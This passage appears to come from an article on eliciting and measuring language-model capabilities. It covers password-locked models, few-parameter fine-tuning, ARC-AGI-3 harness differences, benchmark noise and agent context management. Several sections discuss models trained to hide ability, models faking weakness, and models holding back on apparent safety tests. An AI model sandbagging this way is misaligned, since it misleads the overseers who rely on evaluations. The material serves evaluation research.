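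The quality of the examples mattered. Solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model's performance above Llama 7B's own, but often left it far below its score with the password. Reinforcement learning needed no example solutions, but the locked model had to get some answers right already. This training recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

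The experiments provide less evidence about prompting. For MMLU, the prompts used in training already contained a correct demonstration, so the model had learned to answer badly despite it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to have the models resist clever prompts.

Still, the set-up shows why fine-tuning can succeed where prompt search fails. If the password were three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10¹⁴ possibilities, and a guess with two correct tokens might score no better than one with none. GEPA would then be unable to learn from its errors. Fine-tuning doesn't need the password, because it can weaken the rule that suppresses the good answers. Most useful prompts, such as "Let's think step by step", are much easier to find than a password, so fine-tuning probably has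 a smaller advantage in ordinary models.

The locks may also be easier to break than natural obstacles. In a small experiment with transformers trained from scratch, removing a lock that was present from the start took two to four times as many examples as removing one added later by fine-tuning. In two of the four main tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised its accuracy, although these answers were no better than those it already gave.

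### Changing a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, limited the amount of fine-tuning instead of the number of examples. It trained only a few randomly chosen parameters (individual numbers that training can adjust) and measured

share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

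Between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 200 bytes, about as much information as a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A course in mathematics would not fit into 200 bytes, so a large improvement in mathematics must rely on what the other weights already contain. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, since 10,000 parameters can store 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of text. Also, "up to 50%" describes the best cases, and part of the gap may come from the format of the answers, which takes very little information to learn.

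### Dormant ability or fast learning

Quick improvement does not by itself show that an ability was already there. A model that learns from three examples to answer every question with "B" has learned quickly because the rule is simple. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much usable information a model takes in during fine-tuning:

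EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

with the sum over all training examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.2. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, so its EDL is 2.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.6 bits, so its EDL is 1,400 bits. The first has probably selected something it already had, while the second has had to learn much more from the data.

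As in the Bayesian account of demonstrations, one training example can remove much of the uncertainty if the model only needs to know which of several familiar tasks to do. For example, one answer to "What is 2 + 2?" can show whether to give the number, describe the problem or write another expression with the same value.

EDL depends on the training method, and a badly chosen method can make even a dormant ability slow to appear. Learning the format also causes a rapid early improvement that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. A low EDL could mean either that the skill was dormant or that the rule is easy to learn from scratch. Their paper uses theory and simplified examples, so it doesn't establish where the boundary lies in real language models.

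A control network can help with that last problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to test what information about language GPT-2 contained, then repeated the training on a copy with random weights and therefore no knowledge of language. On the copy, the prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common label, which they had apparently picked up from the training examples. Since the same method worked well on the real GPT-2, most of that success must have depended on the pretrained weights. The comparison is less decisive for complex skills, because pretraining can also help a network learn new things faster.

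Another useful test is to ask questions that the training examples could not have taught the model to answer. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a locked model on problems from one area of mathematics, its performance recovered in the other areas too. This usually happened even when each area had its own password. An ability that returns in areas without training examples was probably there before. In these models, though, a shared mechanism for giving bad answers could make the recovery spread more widely than it would in other models.

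## How the evaluation setup changes the capability that is measured

Many current tests give a model a long task instead of a single question. Software called a harness builds the model's context at every step, writing most of what the model reads. It also carries out the model's actions and may give it tools. A model working in this loop is called an agent. On one set of 25 games, the same model scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 85.1%, depending on the harness.

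### A player that could not see its earlier plans

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A model sees the grid, chooses an action such as a key press or a click, and sees the result. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each level by comparing the model's number of actions with that of a typical human tester:

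level score = min(1.15, human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6, so a model that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still saw its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 42 full grids at one character per cell.

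OpenAI ran the games again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context. The other, compaction, replaces old history with a summary when the context gets too long. With both settings on, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It published only the combined effect of the two settings.

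The 85.1% comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a harness that lets the model run Python code and keep a memory. Anyone can study the public games and design a harness to suit them, so this figure is weak evidence of how the same harness would do on unfamiliar games.

### GPT-6 Astra at equal effort

ARC Prize tests leading models on a semi-private set of games that it does not publish. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

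| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best and come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is largest at low effort and smallest at maximum effort. Astra scored 34 points higher without reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level, by about a third at maximum effort and by more than half with reasoning turned off.

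Surprisingly, the Standard score was higher with reasoning turned off than at low reasoning effort. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it works in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. Chance may also have contributed, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

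*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many accounts compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol had played in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Scores on the public and semi-private games aren't directly comparable either. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

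### Should the harness suit the model?

OpenAI wants tests to match its products. It trains its models to reason with access to their earlier thoughts, and ChatGPT and Codex keep those thoughts, so a test that deletes them measures a setup few users will encounter. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference in scores for Astra in its own runs on unpublished games.

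ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models that all have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

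The two sides agree on some points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. He admits that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

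Whether memory belongs to the model or to its surroundings is still disputed. The Provider Adapter is the relevant setup for someone who wants to know what Codex will do for them. For ranking models, the Standard harness has the advantage of being the same for all of them, but it can still favour some. For example, a model that learned in training to leave itself good notes will lose less when the harness deletes its reasoning.

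### Which part of the harness made the difference

OpenAI changed two things at once, and the Standard harness differs from the Provider Adapter in a third way, by instructing the model to "include any context you want to carry forward" in its reply. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) separated these components for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games.

| Old turns | Told to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score (%) |
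|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The top row is close to the Standard harness and the bottom row is the Provider Adapter. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between them, although the model still couldn't see its earlier reasoning. Removing the sentence about notes lowered the average by 27 points, so one sentence in a prompt may matter a great deal when it affects what the model can read an hour later.

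The exact shares are uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run per game and configuration. Two runs of the same game in the top configuration scored 58.2% and 18.1%, and counting an earlier run of one game instead would have raised the average in the third row from 36.3% to 49.7%. He also chose games on which the two official harnesses were known to differ widely. The benefit of summaries over dropped turns is too large for these problems to explain, but the benefit of retained reasoning could be much smaller or larger than the table suggests.

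### When a difference is larger than chance

Harnesses matter most for agents. In an analysis published by January 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing the setup had much smaller effects on single questions. When it gave an open gpt-oss model the science questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software problems, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

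The number of questions helps to show why the first difference may mean nothing and the second does. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. At 77% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points for one score and 4.2 points for the difference between two independent scores, so a gap of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors. It is also the gap between the best and worst of several settings, which tends to be wide even when all the settings are equally good. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same setup.

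With the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 2.2 points for one score and 3.2 points for the difference between two scores. Gaps of 11 and 15 points are about 3.5 and 4.7 times the latter, far more than chance would normally produce. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller than 3.2 points, because both harnesses are tested on the same problems and the hard ones lower both scores.

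The memory and processing power available to an agent affect its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with unlimited resources than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one task, some models begin by installing standard statistics tools, which uses up the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need little memory.

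Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the configurations match. The size of the effect depends on the tasks, since giving SWE-bench runs five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points.

The service used to reach a model can also introduce errors. When Epoch AI ran open models through different companies' servers, some servers returned empty or shortened replies. One service never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a gpt-oss model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who didn't notice would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

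### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A score from one harness is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as is the best score from a prompt search. Astra's 62.7% was correct for the Standard harness, but it was a very loose bound, because the same model at the same effort scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

A success counts only if the model's own ability produced it. The ARC Prize Foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from people, which is why *ARC-AGI-3* excludes public scores from the official ranking. An agent with web access may find the test's answers online, and some correct answers on multiple-choice tests are guesses. In all these cases the score can exceed the model's ability, so it is no longer a lower bound on that ability.

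Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because the setup may be the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand, so the 0% was due to the setup. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% in both setups. This is some evidence that the limit was in the model itself, though two setups are not many. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.8% and 8.8% on BP35 in four setups. Repeated failure in varied setups, especially ones that work well on other games, makes a lack of ability much more plausible.

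A score below chance almost always indicates a problem with the evaluation setup. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, Epoch AI measured an average of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs. The model often failed to write its answer in the required form and got no credit for those questions. For stronger models, points lost to the setup are harder to detect. Anthropic claimed 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch measured 55%. There is no way to find the exact cause of the difference because testers often don't publish their prompts and settings.

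### Choosing the best prompt on the test itself

If one setup can hide an ability, testers should try several. But the best score will be too high if they choose the best setup using the same questions they report results on. Suppose a model has a 77% chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts it is given. Each prompt's score will vary by about 3 points by chance. The best of the 20 scores will average between 82% and 83%, and the best of 100 would average about 84%. On new questions, the winning prompt would average 77%.

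Real prompts do differ in quality, so the highest score probably reflects both a good prompt and luck. A final measurement on new questions removes the effect of that luck, but only if testers don't use the result to revise the prompt.

The same applies to harnesses. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which an agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness. They tested it with three models on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When they used the same tasks to improve the harness and to score it, the average score rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they held out 34 tasks for scoring, the average was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite. The held-out result gives no evidence of a gain, although 34 tasks are too few to rule out a true gain of two points.

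Much of the apparent benefit came from having several attempts. With the original harness, five independent attempts raised the average to 82.0% when the benchmark's own tests were used to select a correct solution, and to 72.3% when the model had to choose the best one itself. The higher figure is fair only for a programmer who already has such tests.

Rewriting the harness worked far better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 change its memory, tools and instructions while it played, its average score rose from 43.3% to 77.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1% to 38.2%, mostly because of tools it wrote itself, such as a program that compares two frames. The models used each harness only in the game where they had developed it, so these scores measure how well the models adapt to one game with feedback. They don't measure whether the tools would help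 in another game.

### How hard testers should try

The right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI considers one standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models. To find the limits of what current systems can do, it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, though the results are harder to reproduce.

Dangerous abilities are also hard to test for because other people may later put more work into the model than the testers did. Testers can save some of that work by starting with basic elicitation and then examining the failures that remain. A failure is spurious if a little more effort would probably fix it, as when an agent calls a tool in the wrong format. If the agent never understands the problem, the failure is more likely to reflect a real limit in its ability.

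METR's *autonomy evals guide* gives advice on testing whether AI systems can carry out tasks by themselves and checking whether the results are meaningful. The guide warns that testers can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. For example, if an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and testers call 20 of the failures spurious, its success rate could be as high as 60%, but only if it would otherwise have solved all 20. Reporting both 40% and 60% shows how much the result depends on that judgement.

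Testers should also consider whether a model can tell that it is taking a test. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its puzzles, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or its colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of material about the test.

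Such a cue can raise a score by bringing out knowledge of the test that would be no use on an unfamiliar problem. It could also lower one, if a model has learned to hold back when a question looks like a safety test. Password-locked models prove that training can tie good performance to a cue, although researchers created that link on purpose. The Gemini example shows that the model recognised the format, and leaves open whether its score changed. To measure that, testers would have to give the same tasks with and without the cue:

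effect of the cue = performance with the cue − performance without it

Active elicitation also offers some protection against models that fake weakness. A model that could do this in reply to a simple prompt may be less able to after fine-tuning on good solutions.

### What agents keep in their context

Developers of agents regularly have to decide what to keep in context, as with the ARC-AGI-3 harness. A coding agent soon collects whole files, search results, failed commands and long test logs, and *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes how these all take up the same limited context. Keeping everything is simple until the window is full, but accuracy can fall well before then. The harness can instead drop old turns, replace them with a summary, ask the model for notes, or rely on the agent to look things up again.

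Lencevicius tested these choices with short artificial tasks in which an agent saw a fact early on and later needed it to choose among ten options. In half of the tasks, the agent could look the fact up again. The table shows the results for gpt-6-luna, a cheap reasoning model, when the fact appeared too early to be included in a window of recent turns.

| What the harness kept | Lookup possible (%) | No lookup possible (%) |
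|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100 | 100 |
| Recent turns only | 100 | 7.5 |
| Recent turns, with an invitation to take notes | – | 28.5 |
| Recent turns and a summary, with the same invitation | – | 43 |

Dropping old turns didn't reduce accuracy when the agent could find the fact again, but left the agent guessing when it couldn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, succeeding 200 times out of 200 when it could find the fact again and 0 times out of 200 when it couldn't. It declined to choose an option once the fact was gone, so its score of 0%, compared with gpt-6-luna's 7.5%, reflects greater caution rather than worse memory.

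Notes and summaries helped only when they contained the fact the task required. With summaries, gpt-6-luna succeeded in 92% of tasks when it had worked the fact out from clues, compared with 43% when it had only been shown the fact. The summary or notes still contained the fact in 92% and 38.5% of cases, respectively. The model had no advance information about what it would need, and a fact shown in passing was easy to leave out.

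The window of recent turns also cost about three to four times as much as the full history, even though it used 10–16% fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for the start of a prompt if it is the same as in the previous request, and dropping the oldest turn changes the start.

Tests on more realistic tasks agree in part. Lencevicius cites an experiment with ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in which crudely removing old content lowered success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and keeping the agent's plan in context did not make up for the loss. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens across two model families. According to Lencevicius's summary, managing the context mattered more in small windows, mainly because it stopped the agent from running out of space, and letting the agent recover removed text did not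 improve accuracy. This lack of improvement fits his own results if a coding agent can usually reopen the file or rerun the test.

For developers, this suggests protecting information the agent can't get back, such as a user's answer to a question or the outcome of an action it can't repeat. Files and search results are safer to remove. Conclusions from long reasoning fall in between, since the agent could often work them out again, but only by using more tokens, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on every turn.
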